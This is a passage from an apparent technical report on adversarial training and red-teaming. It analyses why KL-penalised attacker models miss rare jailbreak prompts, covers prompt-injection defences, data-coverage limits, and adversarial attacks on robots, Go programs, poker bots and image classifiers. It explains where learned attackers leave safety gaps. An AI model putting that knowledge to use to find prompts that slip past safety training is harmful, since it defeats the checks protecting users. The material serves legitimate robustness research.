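For example, if G is 10⁻³⁰ for an off-topic reply, κ is 10¹⁰ and T is 3, no prompt can produce that reply with a probability above 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Like the bounded real lemma, this argument doesn't depend on how the attacker searches. But there are many harmful replies, and their combined probability under the guide may be far higher. If it is one in a million, the same κ and T give a useless bound above 1. A general-purpose assistant has the additional problem that its domain includes most topics where harm is possible.

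*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) defends against prompt injection by restricting what the system can do. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. Another model reads untrusted material, such as emails, but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any action that breaks a stated security policy. The guarantee covers injected text that tries to trigger a forbidden action, however the attacker words it. It doesn't stop an email from misleading the model that summarises it, or cover a user who directly asks for something harmful.

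## Why a trained attacker searches too little

Nobody can measure ε_A, the attacker's shortfall from its best response, but theory gives three reasons to expect it to be large. The first is that the training objective may reward rare prompts too little for the attacker to send them. The second is that the optimiser may settle on a few successful prompts before finding better ones. The third is that the rounds the two models play may never include the attack that matters. In each case the developer sees the attack success rate stop rising, but the remedies differ. Longer training may help if the optimiser has stopped too early, but not if the attacker already does what its objective rewards.

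### What the KL penalty charges for a rare prompt

Let h(x) be the probability that the current defender replies unsafely to prompt x, and ρ(x) the probability that the reference model writes x. The penalised attacker chooses its own distribution of prompts, q, to maximise

average harm under q − β × KL(q, ρ)

The best choice multiplies each prompt's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its harm:

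q*(x) = ρ(x) × exp(h(x)/β) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(h/β) over the reference distribution, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting q* into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives, for any attacker q,

average harm under q − β × KL(q, ρ) = β ln Z − β × KL(q, q*)

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So q* is the only optimal attacker, and its score is β ln Z. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves this result and shows that the last term is exactly what any other distribution gives up. Dropping that term leaves a bound:

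average harm under q ≤ β ln Z + β × KL(q, ρ)

This is the earlier bound v + βK, with an exact formula for v. An attacker that always sends one prompt, whose reference probability is e^(−n), has a KL divergence of n nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The harm from that prompt is therefore at most β ln Z + βn. Harm is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once n reaches 1/β. That happens at 10 nats with β = 0.1 and at 100 nats with β = 0.01. If each token has a probability of about 14% (2 nats), 100 nats is about 50 tokens.

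The optimal attacker also stops searching at about that point. Suppose β = 0.01, one prompt always produces an unsafe reply, and no other prompt ever does.

| Rarity of the prompt (n) | Tokens at 2 nats each | Score for always sending it | How often the optimal attacker sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nats | 25 | 0.5 | almost always |
| 90 nats | 45 | 0.1 | almost always |
| 100 nats | 50 | 0 | half the time |
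| 110 nats | 55 | −0.1 | once in 22,000 rounds |
| 200 nats | 100 | −1 | once in 3 × 10⁴³ rounds |

At 200 nats, an attack that never fails scores −1, while an attacker that copies the reference model scores about 0. The optimal attacker makes the attack prompt e¹⁰⁰ times more likely than the reference model does, but the prompt is still too rare to appear in any training run. The optimal attacker has no best-response gap in the penalised game, but its gap is almost 1, the largest possible, when measured against an outsider who faces no penalty.

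The penalty depends on the combined probability of all the prompts that work. If an attack needs only 50 of its 100 tokens to be exact and the attacker can sample the rest from the reference model, the penalty is 100 nats, compared with 200 if every token had to be exact. The penalty therefore steers the attacker towards weaknesses it can exploit with many wordings, and away from those that need one exact wording.

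A common attack can also keep a trained attacker from using a rarer, more effective one. Suppose one prompt works 30% of the time and has a reference probability of 10%, while another always works but has a reference probability of e^−80. With β = 0.01, always sending the common prompt scores about 0.28 and always sending the rare one scores 0.2. The optimal attacker sends the rare prompt about once in 2,200 rounds. If the defender learns to resist the common prompt, the attacker will switch to the rare one, so co-training can eventually fix both. Co-training can't fix a prompt with a reference probability of e^−200, because always sending it scores below zero and the attacker won't switch to it even when nothing else works.

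These figures only illustrate the formula, because real training rescales rewards. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, samples several attacks on the same request, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. If one attack in a group of 16 succeeds, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the difference between success and failure counts as about 4.1 instead of 1. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained attackers this way with β = 0.005. The limit would be 200 nats without rescaling, but rescaling raises it to about 400 nats when half the attacks succeed and about 830 when one in 16 does.

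*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* uses a judge to compare pairs of attacks, so its rewards have no fixed unit. In its preference model, an attack that wins 99% of comparisons has a reward advantage of ln 99, or about 4.6. Rescaling the rewards changes the limit, but any reward with a finite range still has one.

### The same formula in control theory and economics

Control theorists reached this exponential average by studying risk. *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (Jacobson, 1973) replaced the usual average of a quadratic cost with the average of its exponential, which can make a few terrible outcomes count for more than many mild ones. The optimal controller was still linear, but unlike the ordinary one, it depended on the size of the noise. Jacobson showed that it also solves a deterministic game.

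The earlier scalar game shows why. Replace the disturbance with random noise w that has mean 0 and variance 1, and let an adversary shift the mean to v. The KL divergence between the two bell curves is v²/2, so a penalty of weight β costs the adversary βv²/2. This is the disturbance penalty R_w v² with R_w = β/2. If the remaining cost from the next state is P times its square, the exponential average is

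β ln(average of exp(P(y + Cw)²/β)) = P̃y² + a constant

with the same P̃ as in the game. The average is infinite unless R_w exceeds C²P, which is also the game's condition. An engineer who ignores opponents and simply weighs costs exponentially, with β = 4.1472, would therefore choose K = −5.4957, the equilibrium controller of the worked example.

Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, connected this to worst-case gain. Of the many controllers that can keep the gain below a given limit, the one that maximises a certain entropy integral is the risk-sensitive controller. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, train a controller in the game by sampling trajectories. Because of these equivalences, the training also solves the risk-sensitive and worst-case problems.

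*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula through later work on control and reinforcement learning by Todorov, Kappen and Ziebart, and concludes that researchers who fine-tune language models "largely rediscovered" it. But the bound is much more useful in the linear system, where harm is unbounded, than in red-teaming, where the bound soon exceeds the maximum possible 100%.

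Economists use the entropy penalty to study decisions made by someone who doubts their own model. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004), a decision maker has one statistical model of the world and fears that it is slightly wrong. An imaginary malevolent agent picks a worse model, subject to a penalty of θ times its relative entropy (KL divergence), so θ plays the role of β. When the uncertain outcome is normally distributed, the agent shifts the mean but not the variance. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* shows that the penalty then equals half of the damage the agent does.

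Hansen and Sargent have a good reason to penalise distance from the model. They want protection against alternatives that are hard to tell apart from it with limited data, since they would already have noticed if the model were grossly wrong. If an alternative differs by 0.01 nats per observation, 100 observations favour the true model by a factor of only about e. If a red-teaming attacker always sends a prompt that has probability e⁻²⁰⁰ under the reference distribution, one observation favours this attacker over the reference by a factor of e²⁰⁰. But past data give no reason to rule this attacker out, because real attackers can change their prompts whenever they like.

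### The case for keeping the penalty

Developers still have practical reasons to penalise the attacker, one of which is that judges make mistakes on nonsense. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), a paper on training more varied attackers, warns that a toxicity classifier may give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3 at random, and that an attacker can learn to exploit these errors. With β = 0.01, a particular string of 50 gibberish tokens at 10 nats each would incur a penalty of 5, far more than any score it could get.

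*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* adds that staying close to readable text makes the search more tractable, because such text is a small part of the space of possible prompts. The paper leaves unreadable attacks to filters that block text a language model finds improbable, which is sensible if the deployed system has such a filter. But the penalty excludes more than the filter would catch. If an attacker always produces the same long prompt, the penalty grows with every token, even when the wording is ordinary.

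*Stable-GFlowNet* drops the overall KL penalty for this reason and checks only the least likely tokens in each prompt. If their average log-probability under the reference model falls below a threshold, the prompt receives a heavy penalty. A 100-token prompt with a surprisal of 2 nats per token can pass this check, even though an attacker that always sent it would have a KL divergence of 200 nats from the reference model. A prompt with a few very unlikely tokens fails, so the search still excludes attacks that rely on gibberish.

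The reference model is also a rough guide to what people type. A developer with a limited budget may reasonably focus on prompts that ordinary users are likely to send, and the penalty automatically steers the search toward them. That argument is weaker for deliberate misuse, because someone who finds a prompt that is improbable under the reference model can publish it for anyone to copy.

### When the optimiser stops early

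Lowering β would let the attacker move further from its reference model, but the penalty also helps to keep its attacks varied. Without the penalty, the attacker maximises only average harm, which is linear in its probabilities, so an attacker with one prompt that works 90% of the time and another that works 89% of the time does best by always sending the first. With β = 0.01 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal attacker sends the better prompt only 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.001, the ratio is about 22,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single outcome to the expected-reward objective itself, so a KL penalty can counteract that pressure but not remove it.

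Even an attacker with a suitable objective may never reach the optimum, because it learns only from prompts it samples. If the attacker had a separate adjustable score for every prompt, an ordinary policy gradient would change each score in proportion to how often the attacker already sent that prompt, so the score of a prompt sent once in a million rounds would barely change. Neural networks do better because learning one attack makes similar attacks more likely, but they still need an initial success.

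In GRPO, if all 16 attacks in a group fail, each one's reward equals the group average, so the group provides no learning signal. At a success rate of one in 1,000, this happens in more than 98% of groups. In Tava's experiment, the share of groups with a signal rose from 39% to 89% as the attackers improved, so training provided the least signal when the attackers most needed to explore.

The first successes can then narrow the search. When one attack in 16 succeeds, GRPO gives it a weight of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so the attacker learns to imitate that one attack's wording. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a prompt-injection attacker overfits to its few successes and its prompts become more alike, which makes it less likely to find a different method. Eventually every attack in a group gets the same reward and the gradient vanishes.

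A KL penalty doesn't reliably stop this. Yin and colleagues split it into two parts:

KL(q, ρ) = −(entropy of q) + (cross-entropy of q with ρ)

The entropy part of the KL penalty rewards variety, while the cross-entropy part rewards prompts that the reference model considers likely. There is little reason to expect an ordinary reference model to assign high probability to successful attacks, so one approach removes the cross-entropy part and adds an entropy bonus only when variety falls too low. But more random wording doesn't necessarily produce new ideas. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that entropy bonuses didn't restore a variety of strategies, and Tava's trained attackers kept only about 62% of the untrained model's diversity while their success rose.

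A developer can test whether the optimiser stopped short of the best penalised score by retraining the attacker from other starting points against the same defender. If any of those runs gets a higher penalised score, the original optimiser stopped too early. If none does, the objective may be limiting the search instead.

### Attacks that the data never cover

Suppose a developer has two versions of a defender and a large log of attacks on them. The table gives the unsafe rates.

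| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Role-play** | 25% | 50% |
| **Ciphers** | never tested | 75% |

Defender 1's worst case is 25% if ciphers always fail against it and 100% if they always succeed. The developer should choose Defender 1 in the first case and Defender 2 in the second. The log is the same in both cases, so the developer cannot determine from it which one is true, however many times they have repeated the three tests.

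These numbers come from a proof in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022), and this report adds the red-teaming labels. The proof shows that no method can guarantee a combined gap ε_A + ε_D below 0.25 in both versions of the game. The best hedge is for each side to split its play evenly between its two options, which gives a gap of exactly 0.25 in either version.

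A fixed dataset must cover everything that can happen when one player keeps its equilibrium strategy and the other does anything at all, or the equilibrium can't be learned from it. Cui and Du call this condition unilateral concentration, and prove that it is sufficient and that no weaker coverage condition is. Covering only the equilibrium itself isn't enough. In the example, if ciphers fail against Defender 1, the equilibrium is role-play against Defender 1. The developer has tested that pair but not the attacker's alternative, ciphers against Defender 1.

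*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) points out that when a learner has no opponent, its data only need to cover the best policy. The learner can settle for a policy that does well in the data without knowing how every alternative would do. A defender can't ignore untested attacks in the same way, because an opponent may choose them.

Coverage also has to be reasonably even. The error of Cui and Du's algorithm is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of samples and C is the largest factor by which the data under-represent a relevant deviation. If an attack makes up one in a million rounds, C is at least a million, so the same guarantee takes about a million times as much data as it would if the attack came up every round.

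*Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) describes the condition as a cross in the payoff table, made up of every attack against the equilibrium defender and every defender against the equilibrium attack. The paper shows that covering the whole cross may be unnecessary, because data on the deviation that looks best under optimistic assumptions can be enough. A developer therefore need not keep testing an attack that has clearly failed. But under optimistic assumptions an untested attack could succeed every time, so the result gives little help with attacks that nobody has tried.

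Unlike in this setting, an attacker in co-training can collect new data, for example by trying ciphers on Defender 1. But its objective and optimiser may both keep it on familiar prompts. Cui and Du's proof also treats every action separately, whereas a developer who tests one cipher learns something about similar ones. Red-teaming depends on this kind of generalisation, but no theorem establishes how far it extends.

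### Persistent excitation

Engineers met a related problem in adaptive control, where a controller estimates the machine's equations while operating it. In the worked example, the state without a disturbance follows

next state = Ax + Bu, with A = 2.7, B = −0.45 and u = 5.4957x

With the controller running, the next value of x is always about 0.227x. An engineer who records x and u in normal operation can't recover A and B from this, because A = 0.227 and B = 0 would fit just as well. Those values would mean that the machine settles without a controller. If the engineer believed this and switched the controller off, the error would grow by a factor of 2.7 at every step.

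The remedy is to add varied test signals to the controller's commands. The data are persistently exciting if, in every fixed-length time window, the signals move by at least a set amount in every direction that matters for the estimates. *Adaptive robust predictive control with sample-based persistent excitation* (2022) compares controllers in a simulation with 30 sequences of random disturbances. The controller that deliberately excited the system narrowed its estimates towards the true values. A version without deliberate excitation and a simple linear controller could improve their estimates only during brief transients.

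Poor excitation can also make a system unstable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) examined how published adaptive controllers behave on machines with fast dynamics that the design model left out. Certain sinusoidal commands, or disturbances in the measured output, could drive the controller's gain up without limit. The high gain then excited the neglected dynamics and destabilised the loop. The gain can keep growing because a typical adaptive rule keeps adjusting as long as there is any error, and a disturbance that the controller cannot cancel leaves some error at every step.

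*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) recounts a theorem on when excitation prevents this drift. For a certain class of systems, everything stays bounded if the excitation is large enough compared with the disturbance. With too little excitation, some signals make the controller's parameter drift to infinity. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) instead force the parameter to stay within preset limits. They prove that this keeps a one-variable system bounded under any command signal, for a class of neglected dynamics that includes the 1985 example.

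Both remedies have counterparts in red-teaming. Varied attacks act as excitation, and the KL penalty on the defender resembles the preset limits, since it restricts how far the defender can drift on prompts that training rarely includes. But the penalty doesn't supply information about those prompts. Excitation is safer for AI developers than for engineers, because a strange prompt in a test environment can't damage a machine. However, a linear system has a known and usually small number of directions to excite, and no one has a comparable list for prompts, so a developer can't check that a set of attacks is varied enough.

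### Protecting only the directions that the attacker explores

In *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026) propose a defence that relies directly on the attacker's search. They consider an AI agent that observes a state and chooses an action, while an adversary shifts the state slightly to cause as much loss as possible. The agent's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how its action changes when the state changes slightly. A common way to stabilise training is to limit this sensitivity to some γ in every direction. Mumcu and Yilmaz limit it only in the directions the adversary follows when it uses gradient ascent to increase the loss.

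They argue that limiting an agent's responses in every direction is wasteful, because the agent has to respond to changing circumstances and a uniform limit makes it sluggish even where no attack would push. They prove that the narrower limit allows every policy the uniform limit allows, so the best permitted policy performs at least as well when there is no attack. They also show that the narrower limit controls how sharply the loss curves along the adversary's path, so an adversary that takes small enough steps keeps making progress without oscillating. This matters for co-training, where an unstable attacker trains the defender poorly.

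The narrower limit allows strictly more policies if the adversary's directions all lie in some smaller subspace. Mumcu and Yilmaz prove this by constructing a policy with sensitivity γ inside the subspace and any M greater than γ outside it. One such policy is enough for the proof, but because M can be arbitrarily large, the construction also shows that the narrower limit doesn't restrict fragility in directions the adversary doesn't explore.

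For example, suppose the state has two components, both starting at zero. The agent's action has two matching components, a copy of the first and 1,000 times the second. The loss is the action's first component, plus (size of the action's second component − 1)² whenever that size exceeds 1. Pushing the state's second component by less than 0.001 doesn't change the loss, so the adversary finds no slope in that direction and pushes only on the first. A push of 0.01 on the first component raises the loss by 0.01, and the agent satisfies the narrower limit with γ = 1. The same push on the second would change the action by 10 and raise the loss by 81.

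This example depends on the flat region. If the loss rose immediately in the second direction, an adversary with exact slopes would find the weakness, and the constraint would then apply to it. The method is therefore safer when small steps towards a serious failure already cause some measurable harm. With jailbreaks they often don't, since a nearly successful prompt may get the same refusal as one that is far from working.

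Mumcu and Yilmaz report no experiments. Their adversary makes continuous changes to a shared state, such as a sudden rise in demand from other agents, rather than writing prompts. They claim that their method preserves more performance at a fixed level of robustness, but this holds only if robustness means resistance to the directions that the adversary follows. A looser limit on the agent's sensitivity in all other directions would restore some protection. If that limit were 10, a push of 0.01 would change the action by at most 0.1, too little to trigger the extra loss. But prompts have no natural measure of size on which to base such a limit.

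## Experiments in simulated control, games and image recognition

Researchers trained adversaries against robots, game programs and image classifiers years before they trained them against language models. Some of these experiments come close to measuring the attacker's gap ε_A, because the researchers could compute the true worst case or train new opponents against the finished system.

### Simulated robots

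*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* tested its alternating scheme on five simulated machines, including a one-legged hopper and a running "half-cheetah". The adversary pushed on chosen points, such as the hopper's foot. The baseline was the same learning algorithm with no adversary, and each method trained 50 controllers per machine from different random starts. With no disturbance at test time, the best adversarially trained controller scored 7% higher than the best baseline on the half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and 8% higher on a two-legged walker. It scored slightly lower on the hopper and on a swimming robot. The adversarially trained controllers also kept more of their reward when the machine's mass or the ground friction changed.

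The controllers trained against an adversary also did better when a new adversary attacked them after training. But the new adversary pushed on the same points and learned in the same way as the old one, so this is weak evidence that the controllers would withstand other kinds of attack.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the controller's commands instead. If the controller chooses a and the adversary chooses b, the robot carries out (1 − α)a + αb, where α sets the adversary's strength. They prove that this game may have no equilibrium unless the players randomise. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the wind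 always comes from the north, the robot learns to push against it and may fall when the wind stops.

To test whether this happens in practice, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs of the hopper. Controllers trained against a single adversary scored well against their own adversary but very badly against those from other runs. Controllers trained against three adversaries, one drawn at random for each episode, still performed well after the swap. The table gives average rewards on separate tests that changed the friction of individual body parts.

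| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Four-legged "ant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random mass and friction | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of adversaries helped the hopper a great deal and the ant hardly at all. Randomising mass and friction, with no adversary, did best on two robots and worst on the half-cheetah, where the controller sacrificed performance at some friction levels to do well at others. The hopper's results peaked at three adversaries. Total simulation time was the same for every population size, so each member of a larger population had less training. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theoretical explanation for why populations help.

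Swapping is also a fairly weak test, because an adversary trained against one controller is rarely the best response to another. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) instead trained new adversaries against each finished controller, from ten random starts. Training with a single adversary gave reasonable protection against random noise, but training with a group gave better protection against the new adversaries. The method updated only the few most damaging adversaries in the group at each step. When it updated all of them, the controller did badly even against the worst adversary in its own training group.

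### Adversaries that are too strong to learn from

In the linear game, the reliable procedure trains the disturbance to its best response before each controller update. With robots, training the adversary this fully can stop the controller from learning anything, because an untrained robot falls over under almost any push and its failures give it little to learn from. The linear procedure avoids this problem by starting from a controller that is already robust.

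Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that for machines that are hard to stabilise, learning to knock them over is easier than learning to keep them up. They constrain both players with a condition from robust control, the dissipation inequality:

change in stored energy ≤ γ² × disturbance energy − cost

"Stored energy" can be any suitable non-negative function of the state, such as the bounded real lemma's certificate Px². Summing the inequality over time gives the same kind of bound on total harm. Zhai and colleagues report that the constraint kept training stable against stronger adversaries, and that a controller trained in simulation flew a real quadcopter better than a conventional feedback controller.

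Other methods adjust the adversary's strength. In *LiRA* (2024), an automatic rule held the disturbance near the level of ordinary noise for the first half of training, while the robot learned the basic dynamics, and then raised it. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) changes the objective to the accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared size of the disturbance. In a linear system that starts at rest, doubling every disturbance quadruples both quantities and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the adversary can raise it only by pushing at better moments or in better directions. The largest possible value of this ratio is the square of the worst-case gain.

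Limiting the adversary's strength can make training succeed, but it increases ε_A for as long as the limit is in place. A developer who trains this way still needs a full-strength adversary for the final test.

### Safety filters built on Isaacs's equation

A safety filter lets a robot get on with its task and takes over only when the next action would put it in danger. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, derive one from a game. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values meaning failure. The value of the game is the smallest margin that the best controller can maintain against the worst disturbance:

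V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u, min over d of V(next state) }

This is a discrete-time version of Isaacs's equation. A state is safe if V is at least zero. Computers can solve the equation on a grid only up to about six dimensions, so ISAACS approximates the solution with three neural networks: a controller, a disturbance and a "critic" that estimates V. It updates the disturbance more often than the controller. It also keeps a leaderboard of past disturbances and draws opponents from it, so that the controller doesn't overfit to the latest one.

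The trained networks can check a proposed action in several ways. The simplest uses the critic to evaluate whether the next state is safe. A more careful check simulates the proposed action, then runs the learned controller, which aims to keep the robot safe, against the learned disturbance. If the simulated robot fails, the filter blocks the action and the learned controller takes over.

In this simulated match, a poor controller loses when a better one would win, so the filter intervenes too often. A poor disturbance misses failures, so the filter allows unsafe actions. Hsu and colleagues therefore keep the learned controller but consider every disturbance within a stated bound instead of the learned one. They simulate the planned path with no disturbance and calculate how far the robot could stray from it.

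For example, suppose a tracking controller halves any deviation at each step, and a disturbance can add up to 0.1. The deviation is then at most 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and never exceeds 0.2. If every obstacle is at least 0.3 from the path, no sequence of permitted disturbances can cause a collision. Real dynamics are not linear, so the calculation also adds a margin for the error of the linear approximation.

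Hsu and colleagues prove that an action that passes this check keeps the robot safe for at least H + 1 steps, where H is the length of the simulation. With their H of 50 and steps of a tenth of a second, the guarantee lasts about five seconds, and each later successful check renews it. The theorem covers any disturbance within the bound, but not larger ones, and it requires a large enough margin for approximation error. In the experiment, they allowed for that error by enlarging the disturbance bound by 5%.

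The experiments tested the filters on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute the true worst disturbance on a grid of 91 million cells. The car started from 395 states where the learned controller could survive that disturbance but the ordinary driving controller would fail. The filter that checked against all disturbances kept the car safe every time, the one that simulated a match against the learned disturbance did so 99% of the time, and the one that used the critic alone 94%. Slightly raising the critic's threshold brought that last filter to 100% too, but this required manual tuning.

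This experiment also gives a rare direct measurement of how often a learned attacker misses a failure. In 12% of the states where the true worst disturbance defeated the learned controller, the learned disturbance did not. A check based on the learned disturbance would have classified that 12% as safe.

In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) nevertheless went back to the single simulated match, because allowing for every disturbance makes a filter much more restrictive. Their four-legged robots had 36 state variables. In simulation, a robot had to reach a stable stance without falling while a learned adversary applied forces of up to 50 newtons. The table gives results for one real robot that people tugged with a rope or made to walk over rough ground, which the training had not modelled.

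| | Simulated match | Critic | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Tugs withstood, up to about 55 newtons | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Rough-ground runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

On rough ground, successful runs took about two and a half times as long with the simulated match as with no filter. A second robot survived 8 of 10 runs with the filter and 7 of 10 with the manufacturer's own walking controller. Nguyen and colleagues warn that nobody could repeat the tugs exactly, so small differences mean little.

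The stated justification for the single match is that a strategy that beats the worst opponent beats all others. This is true of the actual worst opponent, but a match against a learned opponent establishes safety only against that opponent's pushes. The 12% figure from the race car shows that there can be other pushes.

*MAGICS* (2024) improves the training by proving that it converges locally to an equilibrium in which the controller commits first. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies that method to competing robots in a game with 62 observed quantities and 12 control inputs.

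Results depend on the filter's objective as well as on the opponent. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot had to jump a 25-centimetre gap while a learned disturbance applied up to 30 newtons. A filter designed only to prevent failure rarely let the robot complete the jump, much as a language model can avoid every unsafe reply by refusing everything. A filter also designed to reach the far side got the robot across but often let it fall on landing or soon after. Success rose substantially when the objective included staying safe after landing.

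### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and far surpasses the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but couldn't see its parameters.

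"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes two attackers trained to beat the Go program KataGo. The first got KataGo to end the game early and won 99.9% of games against a version that didn't search ahead. Training it took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. After the researchers blocked this attack, the second attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was often above 99% until just before the capture.

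The second attacker was trained with 14% as much compute as KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond human strength. It won 72% when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet amateurs beat the attacker easily. A Go expert on the team learned the attacker's strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

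Go is symmetrical if the players take each colour equally often, so its value is a 50% win rate. A program that loses 97% of games therefore has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points. Self-play could miss such a large weakness because it tests a program only in positions that the program itself tends to reach, against an opponent with the same weaknesses. Suppose a ring of this kind arose in one self-play game in a million, and KataGo always misplayed it. Fixing the mistake would improve its results by at most one game in a million, so training would barely reward the fix. An attacker who can steer every game towards the ring can exploit the mistake every time.

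Some idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, but they require exact best responses to a mixture of all earlier opponents. KataGo's attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats an amateur, and the amateur beats the attacker. Researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer as players improve in games like Go.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added known ring positions to a small share of its self-play games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer. The table shows how the defended programs did against newly trained attackers.

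| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known ring positions | Sacrifice trick | 512 | 91% |
| Known ring positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

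Repeated training did help, as the final defender beat all the earlier attackers, and the separately trained attacker almost never won once the defender searched more deeply. But that attacker still found a new variant of the ring with less than 5% of the defender's compute. The variants look much alike to a human and are equally easy to defend against, but the network seems to have learned each one separately.

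In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did relatively poorly, but the final attacker later beat the defenders from those rounds. A developer who had stopped at one of them might have wrongly concluded that the defender was robust. Tseng and colleagues think that the earlier attackers had got stuck, so the low success rates reflected a large ε_A. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

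The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, and suggest training against a population of strategies. The theory of response oracles supports that suggestion, provided the attackers in the population are close to best responses.

### A cheap lower bound in poker

Training a new attacker for Go takes thousands of processor-days. For poker, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2017) presents a test that takes much less computation. The method, local best response, needs access to the poker program's strategy but no training.

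At each decision, the method uses the program's strategy to work out how likely the program is to hold each possible hand, given its bets so far. It then picks the bet with the highest average winnings, assuming that nobody will raise again after the current bet. This assumption is usually wrong, but the method's winnings are still a valid lower bound on exploitability, because the method is a legal way to play and a perfect opponent would win at least as much.

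Leading programs of the time lost more than three big blinds per hand to it (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. These programs had done well in competitions against one another, but the test quickly showed their developers that those results were little evidence of how the programs would do against an opponent that exploits their weaknesses.

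In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested their own program with local best response, which lost by more than 0.35 big blinds per hand. The program could be nearly perfect, or it could have weaknesses that take a longer plan to exploit. Wang and colleagues point out that the method also relies on rules of thumb specific to poker, so it doesn't carry over to Go.

### Image classifiers and gradient masking

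Attacks on image classifiers usually change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. A single-step attack computes how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. A multi-step attack takes several smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time. This takes more computation, so a developer who has to attack every training image has good reason to prefer the single-step attack.

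*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on small colour photographs, with pixel values changed by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under single-step attack | Under multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 33% | 4% |
| Against single-step attacks | 90% | 95% | 0% |
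| Against multi-step attacks | 87% | 56% | 46% |

The classifier trained against single-step attacks was more accurate on images altered by those attacks than on clean ones. This can happen because the attack uses the correct label to compute the direction of its changes, so the altered pixels can reveal the label. The classifier misclassified every image altered by the multi-step attack.

A small example shows how the single-step attack can fail. Let d be the size of the change, between 0 and 1, and suppose the loss is 4d(1 − d). At d = 0 the slope is positive, so the single-step attack moves to d = 1, where the loss is zero again. An attack with steps of 0.1 climbs to d = 0.5, where the loss reaches its maximum of 1. The classifier is still as vulnerable as before, but the loss now curves so that the single step overshoots the maximum.

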